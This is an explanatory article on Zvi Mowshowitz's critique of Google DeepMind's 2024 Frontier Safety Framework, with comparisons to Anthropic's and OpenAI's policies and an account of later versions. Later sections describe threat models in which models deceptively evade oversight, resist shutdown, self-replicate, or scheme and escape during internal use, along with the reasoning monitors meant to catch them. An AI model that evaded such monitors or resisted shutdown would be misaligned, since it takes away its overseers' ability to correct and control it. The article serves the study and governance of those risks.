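# Zvi Mowshowitz's assessment of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024

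## What DeepMind published and how the review came about

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is a company policy on severe risks from advanced AI models. Google DeepMind, which builds Google's Gemini models, published version 1.0 on 17 May 2024. The seven-page document named the capabilities that would make a model dangerous, described how the company planned to detect them in advance, and listed protections the company might then apply.

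Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the policy a month later, on 18 June, in *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework* (2024). Mowshowitz is an American writer and a former professional player of the card game Magic: The Gathering. His newsletter, *Don't Worry About the Vase*, is now mostly about AI. He publishes a very long weekly roundup of AI news and usually four other posts a week, all free.

### Safety policies that depend on test results

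The basic idea behind the framework came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Nobody knows in advance at what point a model will be able to, say, coach an untrained person through making a pathogen, so the developer ties its protections to that capability rather than to a date or a maximum model size. It tests for the capability regularly as its models grow, and states beforehand which protections it must have in place once the tests find it. If they aren't ready, the developer stops until they are.

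METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) gives the example of a model that could help people build bioweapons. Its developer would have to make sure that no user, inside or outside the company, could get that help. It would also need security good enough that nobody could steal the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and remove its safeguards, so a chatbot's trained refusals offer little protection after a theft. If the developer couldn't control its users, it would have to keep the model out of use, even internally. If it couldn't protect the weights, it would have to secure them as best it could and build no more models with that capability until its security improved.

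METR thought the scheme could appeal both to people who want a moratorium on AI development and to people who think it is too early to worry, since development stops only where the tests find danger. The scheme therefore depends heavily on the tests, and METR admitted that the science was very new and that nobody could be sure of building tests that catch early signs of danger without constantly raising false alarms. Besides thresholds and tests, METR wanted a policy to include a readiness to pause and some way for outsiders to check that the company was doing what it had said. Even then, it expected voluntary policies to fall short of containing the risks, and it did not offer them as a substitute for regulation.

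Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted the first such policy on 19 September 2023 and called it a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Each level pairs a class of capabilities with the protections it requires. ASL-2 covered the models available at the time. ASL-3 was for models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse (something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage) or that show early signs of acting autonomously. Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined but promised to define it before training any ASL-3 model, and to pause whenever its models became more capable than its safety procedures could handle. Its announcement compared the policy to the testing that car and aircraft makers do before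 selling a product.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) on 18 December. The company would rate its models as low, medium, high or critical in four categories of risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It would release only models rated medium or below with their protections switched on, and continue developing only those rated high or below under the same condition.

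### The contents of version 1.0

DeepMind cited both policies in a footnote and thanked METR for its advice. It organised its framework around Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), its term for capabilities at which a model may pose heightened risk unless the developer adds protections. To find them, the company took a domain in which AI might do serious harm, worked out the main ways a model could cause that harm, and asked what minimum capabilities a model would need.

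This produced seven CCLs in four domains. Autonomy has one, for models that can acquire resources and use them to run copies of themselves. Biosecurity has two, for models that help amateurs and models that help experts. Cybersecurity also has two, for models that carry out attacks by themselves and models that help unskilled attackers. The last two, in machine learning research and development (R&D), cover models that greatly speed up AI research or automate it altogether. When assessing a model, DeepMind would include anything the model could do after foreseeable fine-tuning (further training of the finished model) or with extra software that lets it use tools and act.

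All seven critical capability levels are about misuse, including the one for autonomy, which concerns people who misuse a model that can act on its own. DeepMind left misalignment, meaning harm from a model that acts against its developers' intentions, to a future version of the framework.

DeepMind would test its models with "early warning evaluations". A model that passes one may reach a CCL before the next round of tests. The company aimed to test each time a model's effective compute had grown sixfold, and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms so that models trained by different methods can be compared.

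Since a model could cross a threshold between two rounds of testing, DeepMind wanted a buffer. It would make the tests easy enough that a model was sure to pass them at least a factor of six in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, before it reached the CCL. Suppose a dangerous capability would appear at 100 units of effective compute. The model should then pass the tests by about 17 units. If DeepMind tests at 15 units and finds nothing, the next test comes at 90, and the model passes that one before it reaches the threshold. A well-designed test therefore guarantees some warning, but not necessarily much. In this example, DeepMind learns of the problem when the model is already nine tenths of the way to the threshold.

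In May 2024 DeepMind still had to design these evaluations, but it had earlier work to build on. In the company's announcement, *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) pointed to a suite of dangerous-capability tests that its Frontier Safety Team had already tried on its best models. The team had also looked at ways to measure how close a model is to succeeding at a task it still fails, which is roughly what an early warning requires.

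Once a model passed the tests, DeepMind would write a response plan based on the results, any other risks the review had found, and how the company intended to use the model. Dragan and colleagues added that the plan should weigh the overall benefits and risks. If a model passed before suitable protections were ready, DeepMind would pause further deployment or development, or else "implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests. Both options were meant to ensure that no model reached a CCL without adequate security, and that no model that had reached one was released without adequate safeguards. Mowshowitz summarised this as a promise to halt until the protections are in place, which is a little generous, because the text allows more precise testing instead of a halt, at least while the model is still short of the CCL.

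DeepMind graded protections on two scales. Security levels, from 0 to 4, describe how well the company guards a model's weights against theft, from ordinary industry practice to weights that almost no human can access. Deployment levels, from 0 to 3, describe how hard it is to misuse a model once people have access to it. Level 0 is standard safety training and filters, while level 3 requires high confidence that nobody can access the dangerous capability, which DeepMind described as an open research problem. Version 1.0 has no table matching CCLs to levels of protection. DeepMind listed that as future work, along with better risk estimates, stronger methods for eliciting a model's capabilities, and a role for outside experts.

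The level numbers are easy to misread. Six of the seven CCLs are labeled "level 1", and there is also a security level 1 and a deployment level 1, but these numbers are unrelated. A model that reaches "cyber autonomy level 1" does not automatically call for security level 1 and may well need much stronger protection. Mowshowitz also noted, when he tried to work out which protections he would want for which CCL, that "level 1" is not equally alarming in every domain. Readers used to Anthropic's policy are especially likely to misread the numbers, because that policy uses a single number for capabilities and protections, so a model with ASL-3 capabilities requires ASL-3 protections.

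DeepMind aimed to have the framework in operation by early 2025, which it expected to be well before the risks materialised. It described the framework as exploratory and said it would probably change a good deal. Version 2.0 replaced it on 4 February 2025, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI policy documents.

### From publication to review

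Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI strategy and governance, responded to the framework first. Less than three weeks earlier, he had launched AI Lab Watch, a website that rates AI companies on their safety practices. In *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (2024) he described the project as unfunded, unaffiliated and "just me". On 17 May he posted a link to DeepMind's text on the Effective Altruism Forum under the title *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework* (2024), and wondered in a parenthesis whether it deserved to be called a responsible scaling policy (RSP). He hoped that DeepMind had rushed to publish something before the AI summit in Seoul the following week, and that stronger and more detailed plans would follow.

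Stein-Perlman posted his full critique, *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious* (2024), nine and a half hours after the link, according to the times on his forum page. It is less hostile than its title suggests. He thought DeepMind had chosen good risk categories and found what it said about testing reasonable.

In *AI #65*, his roundup of 23 May 2024, Mowshowitz called the preceding fortnight the busiest yet for AI news. OpenAI had released a new model, GPT-4o, and was in a public row over staff departures. He put off eight topics for lack of time, including DeepMind's policy. He said only that first reports called the policy unambitious and that he was reserving judgment. By the roundup of 30 May he had dealt with some of the backlog, and he told readers that the DeepMind post should be up the next day, but it did not appear until 18 June.

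By then Mowshowitz had read Stein-Perlman's critique, which he cites several times, so his agreement with it adds less confirmation than an independent review would. He does differ from Stein-Perlman on OpenAI's framework, saying near the start that he thinks better of it, though he had little faith that OpenAI would stick to it.

Mowshowitz had already written about responsible scaling policies in general, and had reviewed OpenAI's document category by category in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* (2023). He criticized its vague wording and thresholds he thought too high, but said it had exceeded his expectations. DeepMind was the last of the three companies to publish, and could learn from both earlier policies.

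Mowshowitz began his assessment with thanks. He wrote that even a highly incomplete framework is far better than none, because people outside the company can then see its plans and criticise them. In the end, he had to agree with Stein-Perlman that the document was "weak and unambitious", and he found it disappointing compared with what he had expected.

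## The danger thresholds and the protections against them

Mowshowitz's two main complaints about the substance of version 1.0 were that a model had to be extremely capable before it reached any of the CCLs, and that DeepMind hadn't decided what it would do when one did. The table gives the seven CCLs as Google DeepMind (2024) defined them, with his reactions from *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework*.

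| CCL | What the model can do | Mowshowitz's reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy 1 | Acquire resources by itself and use them to run and sustain more copies of itself on rented hardware | "A five alarm fire" |
| Bio amateur enablement 1 | Significantly help a non-expert develop a known biological threat | Probably a five alarm fire in the wrong hands |
| Bio expert enablement 1 | Significantly help someone with a PhD or more develop a new biological threat that could cause a very serious incident | The same (he treats the two biosecurity levels as one) |
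| Cyber autonomy 1 | Fully automate opportunistic attacks on poorly defended organisations | Presumably quite bad without protections |
| Cyber enablement 1 | Enable an amateur to carry out severe attacks, such as disrupting critical national infrastructure | A five alarm fire in the wrong hands |
| Machine learning R&D 1 | Greatly accelerate AI research, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress | "The confusing one" |
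| Machine learning R&D 2 | Automate the whole of AI research and development at a fraction of the cost of human labour | "The singularity" |

Mowshowitz first responded to the list by asking whether it was the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by their energy use and starts with one that controls the energy of an entire planet. He added that he was not entirely kidding.

Machine learning R&D 1 confused Mowshowitz because DeepMind treated it as a misuse risk, fearing that malicious actors could use the model to build cutting-edge AI systems of their own. He hoped Google would never release such a model anyway, if only for ordinary business reasons. He associated machine learning R&D 2 with the singularity, the hypothetical point at which AI improves itself too fast for humans to follow. This was hardly an exaggeration, since DeepMind itself wrote that the capability might allow "hyperbolic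 growth", which in mathematics means growth that approaches infinity within a finite time.

### Are the thresholds too high?

Mowshowitz judged several of the CCLs by the four-step scale in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and the comparison works well for autonomy. OpenAI (2023) rated a model critical if it could "profitably survive and replicate in the wild" with minimal human instruction. DeepMind did not mention profit, but a model that keeps copies of itself running on rented hardware needs money to pay for it. DeepMind had no lower step for autonomy, whereas OpenAI's medium rating, two steps below critical, already covered a model that could reliably carry out varied chains of actions and acquire resources, for instance by renting a cloud server or completing a small freelance job.

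Mowshowitz also called the biosecurity threshold "very close" to critical, which is a little too strong. For amateurs, OpenAI rated a model high if it enabled people with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, to create a known threat, and critical if it enabled anyone to do so. DeepMind's "non-expert" could mean either. For experts, OpenAI rated help with any new threat as high and help with a highly dangerous one as critical, such as a threat comparable to the pathogens that US health authorities class as most dangerous. DeepMind's "incident of high severity" falls somewhere between the two, though closer to critical because the accompanying explanation mentions exceptionally harmful agents. Both biosecurity CCLs therefore fall in the range from high to critical on OpenAI's scale.

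Mowshowitz placed Cyber autonomy 1, the lowest of the thresholds, between OpenAI's medium and high levels. That seems right, since a model at OpenAI's medium level saves a human attacker a good deal of time, while one at the high level can find valuable exploits against well-defended targets by itself. DeepMind described a model that needs no human attacker but succeeds only against weak targets. Mowshowitz thought such a model should count as at least high.

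Mowshowitz considered OpenAI's critical thresholds too high as well, and none of this shows that DeepMind was laxer overall. Stein-Perlman had a similar impression of DeepMind's list, since six of the seven capabilities struck him as a very big deal in everyday terms and about four as a big deal for the survival of humanity. But he added that nobody can call a threshold too high without knowing which protections it triggers, and version 1.0 didn't specify them.

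A very high threshold can be acceptable if reaching it means a full stop and weaker protections begin well before, but it is dangerous if the company adds nothing until a model reaches it. A commenter under Stein-Perlman's post suspected that DeepMind may not be planning much beyond its current protections until such serious capabilities arrive, since they are only "level 1".

### Levels of protection without a plan

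DeepMind's five security levels deal mainly with who can get at a model's weights:

- Level 0 is ordinary industry practice, such as multi-factor authentication and basic access controls.
- Level 1 restricts access to the most valuable models and separates models in development from those in use.
- Level 2 stops most people outside the core research team from reaching the weights on their own authority.
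- Level 3 confines access to hardened, tamper-resistant workstations with extra logging.
- Level 4 keeps the weights away from humans almost entirely, on specialised hardware that even well-funded attackers would struggle to break into.

Stein-Perlman was surprised that DeepMind called level 0 the status quo, because Google's reputation had led him to assume that Google was already at level 2 or 3. He also thought the list was too narrow. A DeepMind employee replied that the list left out many measures because Google already took them, including a programme against insider threats and advanced red-teaming, in which a company's own testers play the attacker. If so, level 0 understates Google's security.

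The deployment scale runs from standard safety training at level 0 to blocked access at level 3. At level 1, the developer aims its safeguards at the particular dangerous capability and tests them periodically. Level 2 requires a safety case, a written argument that the safeguards keep the risk low enough, and testers must confirm before release that the safeguards meet the target.

Mowshowitz considered security level 0 "utterly bonkers" for Gemini 1.5 Pro, then one of Google's leading models, although the major companies appeared to be at that level. He would settle for level 2 for the time being, with preparations to go higher. He would aim for level 3 if every company did, but saw little point in it while rivals left similar models at level 0. He was much more relaxed about deployment. He thought level 0 there would set a bad precedent but not cause anything very awful, and he wanted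 a somewhat higher level mainly to build good habits.

He would require stronger protections as models grew more dangerous. For a model that had reached no CCL, he wanted security level 2 or 3 and deployment level 1, close to what he wanted for Gemini 1.5 Pro. A model at a level 1 CCL would need security level 4, and he would not release it. At level 2, which only machine learning R&D has, he would delete the weights unless the developers had built the model on purpose and understood what they were doing far better than anyone currently does.

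In Mowshowitz's view, a developer should move through most of DeepMind's security levels before its model reaches any Critical Capability Level (CCL), and adopt the highest security level when it reaches the first. The intermediate levels therefore do little to distinguish between CCLs. This follows from his belief that the CCLs describe emergencies. Someone less alarmed by cyber autonomy 1 could make more use of the intermediate levels.

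Mowshowitz could not tell what DeepMind itself would do in each case. "We have mitigation levels, but we have no mitigation plans", he wrote. This is his most important objection, and DeepMind had conceded the point by leaving those plans for later. DeepMind said it was waiting because the right balance between safety and access depends on how a model is developed and used, which it expected to understand better later. Yet the framework's introduction lists preparing such plans in advance as a core component of this kind of policy, so the framework was unfinished by its own standard.

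Stein-Perlman also saw a problem in DeepMind's promise to write a response plan once a model had reached the threshold in its early warning tests, because the company might not decide on protections until then. Deciding beforehand is valuable partly because the company does not yet have a finished model that it wants to sell.

### What the later versions required

In version 2.0, released in February 2025, DeepMind partly linked the danger thresholds to protections. It replaced its own security scale with one from RAND, an American research institute. RAND's five levels are based on how strong an attacker the defences should withstand. The text in AGORA's archive recommends level 2 for the CCLs on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, level 3 for a model that substantially accelerates AI research, and level 4 for one that automates it.

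These numbers are lower than they look beside those in version 1.0, which used a different scale. DeepMind had equated its old security level 1 with roughly RAND level 3, and its old level 4 with RAND level 5. The match is approximate because RAND had not yet published its final report. Even so, the protection that DeepMind recommended in 2025 for a model that could help cause mass casualties appears to be below the old level 1, and so below what Mowshowitz wanted for a model with no dangerous capabilities. He had asked for the equivalent of RAND level 5 for a model at a level 1 CCL, but DeepMind did not recommend that level of protection for any model.

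DeepMind justified its choice for CBRN by arguing that the people such a model would help most have few resources and are unlikely to be able to steal it. For cybersecurity, it argued that defenders may benefit from the same models and that tighter security slows innovation. The CBRN argument is weaker than the cybersecurity one, because a capable thief could steal the weights and publish them for everyone else. DeepMind also argued that its recommendations would do little good unless the whole industry followed them. Mowshowitz had said much the same about security level 3.

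For deployment, DeepMind replaced its four levels with a single procedure. When a model reaches a misuse CCL, the company develops safeguards, tests them and writes a safety case, which a governance body must approve before general release. In *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind said it now thought every critical capability deserved this thorough process. In effect, something like the old level 2 became the rule for all of them. This is better than a menu of options, but it only sets out how the company will decide and doesn't specify how strong the safeguards must be.

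Google kept this arrangement and raised the security recommendations for misuse in *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1*, published on 17 April 2026. For the CBRN, cyber and manipulation CCLs, it now recommends "Security Level 2+", which is RAND level 2 plus protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals, with measures such as background checks, dedicated teams for insider risk and round-the-clock incident response. The recommendations for machine learning R&D stayed at levels 3 and 4. But Google also wrote that it may choose the specific protections only when a model reaches a threshold, because it can't always anticipate what will be appropriate, so Stein-Perlman's worry about timing still applies.

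The thresholds also changed, mostly in ways Mowshowitz would not have liked. Version 2.0 has no CCL for a model that acquires resources and copies itself, the first of his five alarm fires. DeepMind also merged the two biosecurity CCLs into one for CBRN weapons, which covers helping people with few resources, and so dropped the separate threshold for experts who develop new pathogens. In *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (September 2025), Google removed cyber autonomy, the lowest threshold on the original list. Flynn, King and Dragan write in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) that the company had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest treatment.

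The history of machine learning R&D 1 is more mixed. DeepMind first lowered its example from a threefold to a twofold acceleration, measured in version 2.0 against the pace of 2020 to 2024. Google then removed the number. The wording also changed from a model that "could" accelerate research to one that "has been used" to do so, so a model reaches the CCL only after the acceleration has happened. Google argues that nobody is likely to try harder than Google to speed up AI research with its models, so its own progress is good evidence of what they can do. This is a reasonable way to measure the models' capabilities, but it makes the threshold less useful as a warning. In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) recorded no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D, although the company was automating some parts of the work.

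In version 3.1, Google partly addressed the complaint about high thresholds by adding "tracked capability levels", which sit below the CCLs and concern harm that is "significant but not severe". A model that reaches one goes through a similar but lighter process of assessment and protection. Only CBRN weapons and stealth and situational awareness have a tracked level; cyberattacks and manipulation do not. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI capability*, counted five CCLs in addition to the two tracked levels and found that version 3.1 was still the newest edition in late September.

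*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), an assessment by a member of the research group GovAI, welcomes the new levels because they start risk management earlier. It also criticizes Google for not explaining where significant harm ends and severe harm begins, although this is the only real difference between the tracked level for CBRN weapons and the CCL above it.

### The dangers missing from version 1.0

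Mowshowitz thought persuasion was the obvious omission. DeepMind had included it in its paper on testing for dangerous capabilities and had evaluated Gemini 1.5 for it, so he presumed the company would add it. Stein-Perlman disagreed in a comment under the review. He thought AI research, autonomy, cyberattacks and perhaps CBRN weapons were much more likely than persuasion to lead to extreme harm, especially over the next few years, and he guessed that DeepMind's safety team thought so too.

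DeepMind left persuasion out of version 2.0 as well, which fits that guess. Mowshowitz's prediction came true sixteen months after the first version, when Google added a CCL for "harmful manipulation" in version 3.0. It covers models that can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, to the point of causing severe harm. Google calls the CCL exploratory, but the Gemini 4 Argon report includes an assessment of it.

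Mowshowitz was less concerned about the framework's narrow focus on biology, because he thought chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons were worth checking for but a lower priority. DeepMind was already testing for them in 2024 and added them to the framework in version 2.0.

Mowshowitz also wanted companies to search for unforeseen dangers, and said that all three frameworks lacked this. He was wrong about OpenAI, which had made the search for "unknown-unknowns" one of the five elements of its policy and promised a continual process for finding new categories of risk. He was largely right about DeepMind, since version 1.0 of its framework says only that further risk domains may come into scope. By version 3.1, Google had made risk identification the first step of its process, drawing on its own research and outside work. That version only partly meets his objection, because it doesn't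 describe any tests for unexpected capabilities.

The biggest omission was misalignment. A DeepMind employee, commenting on Stein-Perlman's critique, explained that deliberate misuse had seemed more likely to appear first. Mowshowitz agreed that misalignment probably wouldn't be a threat for a while, but he was less certain than DeepMind seemed to be and wanted the company to start checking for it, perhaps as part of its autonomy tests. It also bothered him that DeepMind listed "misaligned AI" as one more possible risk, which suggested to him that the company thought of models as aligned unless something specific went wrong. He thought models would be misaligned by default unless developers managed to align them.

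DeepMind addressed this subject in version 2.0 as "deceptive alignment", meaning AI systems deliberately undermining human control. It defined two levels of "instrumental reasoning". At the first, a model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that DeepMind can't rule out its seriously undermining human control. DeepMind's remedy was an automated monitor that reads the model's written reasoning. At the second level, such monitoring is no longer enough, and DeepMind had no remedy yet. Developers were to show that a model would be safe even if it were trying to undermine them. This is much closer to Mowshowitz's view, because the argument for safety doesn't depend on the model's good intentions.

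Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) presented resistance to shutdown as a main theme of the next version, 3.0. In that version, Google extended its safety cases for models at the machine learning R&D CCLs to cover misalignment. But it labelled the section on instrumental reasoning "illustrative only" and included no criteria in it for deciding whether a model's risk was acceptable.

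In version 3.1, Google turned the first instrumental reasoning level into the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, with almost the same definition, and dropped the second. The threshold has consequences again, because a model that reaches it now gets periodic risk assessments. But it is strange that Google places a model that might significantly undermine human control in the class of "significant but not severe" harm. Google may also accept the risk if it judges the model very unlikely to have the necessary inclinations, which restores some of the reliance on good intentions that Mowshowitz distrusted. The GovAI assessment calls this arguably the most important tracked level to get right, and criticises Google for defining it vaguely and not naming the tests that would show whether a model has reached it.

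The last gap Mowshowitz identified was the danger a model could pose before its release. Version 1.0 protected against theft and against misuse after release, which he thought was enough for the models of 2024. But he argued that a much more capable model could do harm through any contact with the outside world, including conversations with its testers. Stein-Perlman worried particularly about models that scheme or escape while a company uses them internally to develop AI. The DeepMind employee replied that "deployment" normally meant external release, but that machine learning R&D and many of the other CCLs would require thinking about internal use.

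Google acted on this in version 3.0 by requiring an approved safety case before large-scale internal use of a model that had reached a machine learning R&D CCL. In version 3.1, it based the requirement on risk instead of scale, so that it covers internal uses such as automating AI research or building security infrastructure. It also applied a lighter requirement to models at the stealth level. For models that reach only a misuse CCL, Google relies on its ordinary controls over staff. It exempts "further development" from the deployment safeguards in every domain, so they don't cover a model that is still in training or being used by its testers.

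## Comparison with Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies

All three companies planned to catch dangerous capabilities by testing their models at intervals, so it matters how much effective compute can increase between tests. Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase, while Anthropic chose a fourfold increase and OpenAI a twofold one. In *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework*, Mowshowitz called DeepMind's choice "at best pushing it".

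The difference adds up over a generation of models. Mowshowitz cited outside estimates that OpenAI's rule could require up to eight rounds of tests between GPT-4 and GPT-5, though perhaps closer to four. Eight doublings multiply effective compute by 256, and four multiply it by 16. The three schedules compare as follows over the same growth.

| Company | Rise between tests | Rounds in a 16-fold rise | Rounds in a 256-fold rise | Other occasions for testing |
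|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 6-fold | 1 | 3 | Every three months of fine-tuning progress |
| Anthropic | 4-fold | 2 | 4 | Every three months |
| OpenAI | 2-fold | 4 | 8 | Any major algorithmic breakthrough |

In the smaller case, DeepMind would test once, at a sixfold rise, and would not have to test again until a 36-fold rise.

Mowshowitz doubted that OpenAI would manage even four rounds, because the estimates assumed that training would pause for each one. OpenAI's text doesn't require those pauses. It mentions testing checkpoints, which are saved copies of a partly trained model, and a company can test a copy while training continues. The testing still takes a lot of work, because testers have to draw out everything the model can do.

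A sixfold rise in effective compute implies a much smaller increase in the size of the model. Training compute is roughly proportional to model size multiplied by the amount of training data. Developers usually increase the two in proportion, so a model 2.5 times larger needs about 6.25 times the compute (2.5 × 2.5). DeepMind put the equivalent growth in size at 2 to 2.5 times, but warned that there is no direct relationship. Effective compute also counts better algorithms, so it can rise sixfold without the model growing.

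Mowshowitz's main worry about wide gaps between tests was that they rely on capabilities rising smoothly. DeepMind can design a test that a model will pass while still a factor of six short of a CCL only if the capability builds up gradually enough to be recognizable at that distance. If a model can do almost nothing useful for a cyberattack at 15 units of effective compute and nearly everything at 90, DeepMind will find nothing at 15 even with an easy test. All three companies relied on the same assumption, but a company that tests at every doubling doesn't have to predict nearly as far ahead.

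Mowshowitz did not mention another weakness in DeepMind's schedule. Anthropic combined its fourfold interval with a sixfold safety buffer, making the buffer larger so that training could safely continue during the tests. DeepMind's interval and buffer were both sixfold, which left no such margin. If the danger threshold were 100 units and a test at 15 found nothing, Anthropic would test again at 60, DeepMind at 90, and OpenAI at 30, although OpenAI set no numerical buffer and relied on forecasts for advance warning.

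Mowshowitz welcomed DeepMind's three-month check on fine-tuning but saw no reason to expect checks on a fixed schedule to catch problems reliably. He did not mention that Anthropic also had a three-month check. OpenAI's rule answers his objection better because it calls for checks after algorithmic breakthroughs, which, unlike the passing of three months, are a reason to expect new capabilities.

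But more frequent testing isn't always better. Anthropic lengthened its three-month interval to six months in October 2024 because, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the shorter interval had led teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones. It also dropped its fixed sixfold buffer then, reasoning that the science was too immature for anyone to determine how large a buffer should be. That reasoning also casts doubt on DeepMind's figure.

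### Separate ratings or a single level

DeepMind and OpenAI rated each dangerous capability separately, while Anthropic assigned one AI Safety Level (ASL) to the model as a whole. Mowshowitz considered this a substantial difference in philosophy and thought it would be nice if the companies standardised.

Under Anthropic's first policy, a model that is dangerously good at biology but poor at hacking is an ASL-3 model and must meet every ASL-3 requirement, including testing by experts who try to misuse it for cyberattacks. OpenAI could concentrate on the biology. It said it preferred this approach because capabilities don't all improve at the same rate, specialists can build better tests for their own fields, and targeted safeguards reduce the need for broader and more disruptive measures.

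The two designs differ less in what triggers restrictions. At OpenAI, a single high rating was enough to block a release, and at Anthropic, either dangerous misuse or early signs of autonomy was enough to make a model ASL-3. In October 2024, Anthropic moved towards the other companies' design by redefining ASLs as sets of safeguards and linking them to separate capability thresholds, to target its protections more precisely.

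### What the companies promised to stop

OpenAI could release a model only if its risk with safeguards in place was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that risk was high or lower. Both limits were somewhat flexible, since the company could count restricting a model to trusted users as a safeguard and could continue work that made the model safer.

In his December 2023 review, Mowshowitz responded to OpenAI's limit on development with "No no no no no!" He argued that a model that reaches the critical level during training is already dangerous before anyone has shown that the safeguards work, and he did not trust the training process to be safe at that point. He wanted OpenAI to stop as soon as further development might take a model to the critical level, without counting any safeguards. OpenAI promised to act on forecasts, but only by having enough safeguards ready in time.

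Anthropic's plan was the most detailed. If a model set off the ASL-3 tests before the security measures were ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. If it found that the test was too sensitive, it could write a better one, but it would have to amend the policy, with the board's approval, before resuming training. If the model really was close to the threshold, training would stay paused until the protections were in place. If the model had already crossed it, staff would lock down the weights immediately and senior executives would consider deleting them.

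DeepMind also allowed for more precise tests, but it could develop them instead of halting, whereas Anthropic would halt while it wrote them. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore had firmer rules for stopping than DeepMind did, at least on paper.

### OpenAI's policy and OpenAI's conduct

By June 2024, Mowshowitz had more doubts about OpenAI than about its policy, which he thought would be pretty good if the company implemented it in spirit. He wrote that a framework is worth nothing if the company doesn't follow it, and not much if the company follows only the letter of it.

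Mowshowitz cited OpenAI's recent behaviour as evidence. The company had publicly promised computing power to its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. In his account, OpenAI broke that promise, drove out its top safety staff and retaliated against an employee who had gone to the board about cybersecurity.

He also discussed Stein-Perlman's complaint that OpenAI had released GPT-4o without sharing its risk scorecard. He found this partly forgivable, because GPT-4o was arguably no stronger than GPT-4 apart from its handling of sound and images, but he thought it set a bad precedent. The release did not clearly breach OpenAI's policy. OpenAI had described the scorecard as a section of its public document, but its accountability rules only made reports and decisions visible inside the company. Mowshowitz had noted in 2023 that a commitment to publish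 the reports would have been better.

He had been much more positive about OpenAI's framework in December 2023, when it exceeded his expectations. He called its testing at every doubling of effective compute "great" compared with Anthropic's testing at every fourfold increase. He liked that the board could reverse management's decisions, which gave it an option short of firing the chief executive. He was less happy that nobody else could block a risky release. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group could only make recommendations, and he wanted the technical team, the advisers, the management and the board each to have a veto.

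The text of OpenAI's policy did not change between Mowshowitz's two reviews of it. In the first, his approval was conditional, and he warned that the policy relied on OpenAI honouring its spirit and not gaming the measurements. By the second, he no longer believed OpenAI would do so. This makes OpenAI's policy an awkward standard for judging DeepMind's, because a company can easily write strict rules if it doesn't intend to follow them.

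### Microsoft and Google

Mowshowitz saw Microsoft as "a giant hole" in OpenAI's framework. He wrote that OpenAI shared all its models with Microsoft, where the framework did not apply. He had a low opinion of Microsoft's record. The company had said that a safety committee approved its tests in India of the chatbot later known as Sydney, and then had to retract the statement.

OpenAI's policy contains no rule for Microsoft, only a remark that safeguards might include alerting distribution partners. Stein-Perlman was more cautious in *DeepMind’s “Frontier Safety Framework” is weak and unambitious*, where he wrote only that OpenAI might be required to share its models. He also reported Microsoft's statement that the two companies had a joint safety board that reviewed models above certain capability thresholds before release. Microsoft had published neither the thresholds nor any details of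 past reviews, so outsiders couldn't tell how far the board made up for the missing rule.

Mowshowitz contrasted this with Anthropic, which has no parent company, and with DeepMind, "whose framework explicitly applies to all of Google". The contrast with Anthropic was well founded, and he could have strengthened it by noting that Anthropic's first policy required contracts binding distribution partners to the same or similar safety measures. OpenAI lacked such a clause.

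Mowshowitz was wrong about DeepMind, because version 1.0 of the framework does not say that it applies to all of Google. DeepMind wrote that the framework was "intended to complement" Google's existing safety practices, and Dragan and colleagues described it the same way in the announcement. In practice, the framework would have affected much of Google, because DeepMind builds the Gemini models used in Google's products. But neither document specifies what would happen if another part of Google trained a powerful model or wanted to release one against DeepMind's advice.

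### The missing ASL-4

Anthropic's policy also had a large gap, because it left the definition of ASL-4 for later. Anthropic guessed that an ASL-4 model might be the main source of national security risk in a major field such as biological weapons, survive and replicate in the real world, or greatly strengthen a malicious AI programme. It warned that the final definition would probably look quite different. By June 2024, nine months had passed without any change, and Mowshowitz wrote that this was starting to be concerning.

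Under Stein-Perlman's critique of DeepMind, a commenter asked whether he was too easy on Anthropic, whose policy he had called "promising" while calling OpenAI's "unpromising". The commenter agreed that OpenAI's thresholds were too high, but pointed out that OpenAI had at least said what it would do about the most dangerous models, while Anthropic had avoided the same criticism by making no commitments about them. The commenter suggested that calling Anthropic's policy promising might reward it for not engaging with the hardest part of the problem.

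Stein-Perlman replied that Anthropic's plans for ASL-3 were reasonable and OpenAI's thresholds and commitments were not. He gave particular weight to models used only within a company, saying that Anthropic treated internal use much like a public release, whereas OpenAI had almost no protections for it. The commenter agreed that this counted in Anthropic's favour, but added that OpenAI's critical rating also restricted internal use. Stein-Perlman also thought it mattered that Anthropic knew about the gap in its policy and admitted it, since a later version might still be excellent. He conceded that this was little evidence about the current version.

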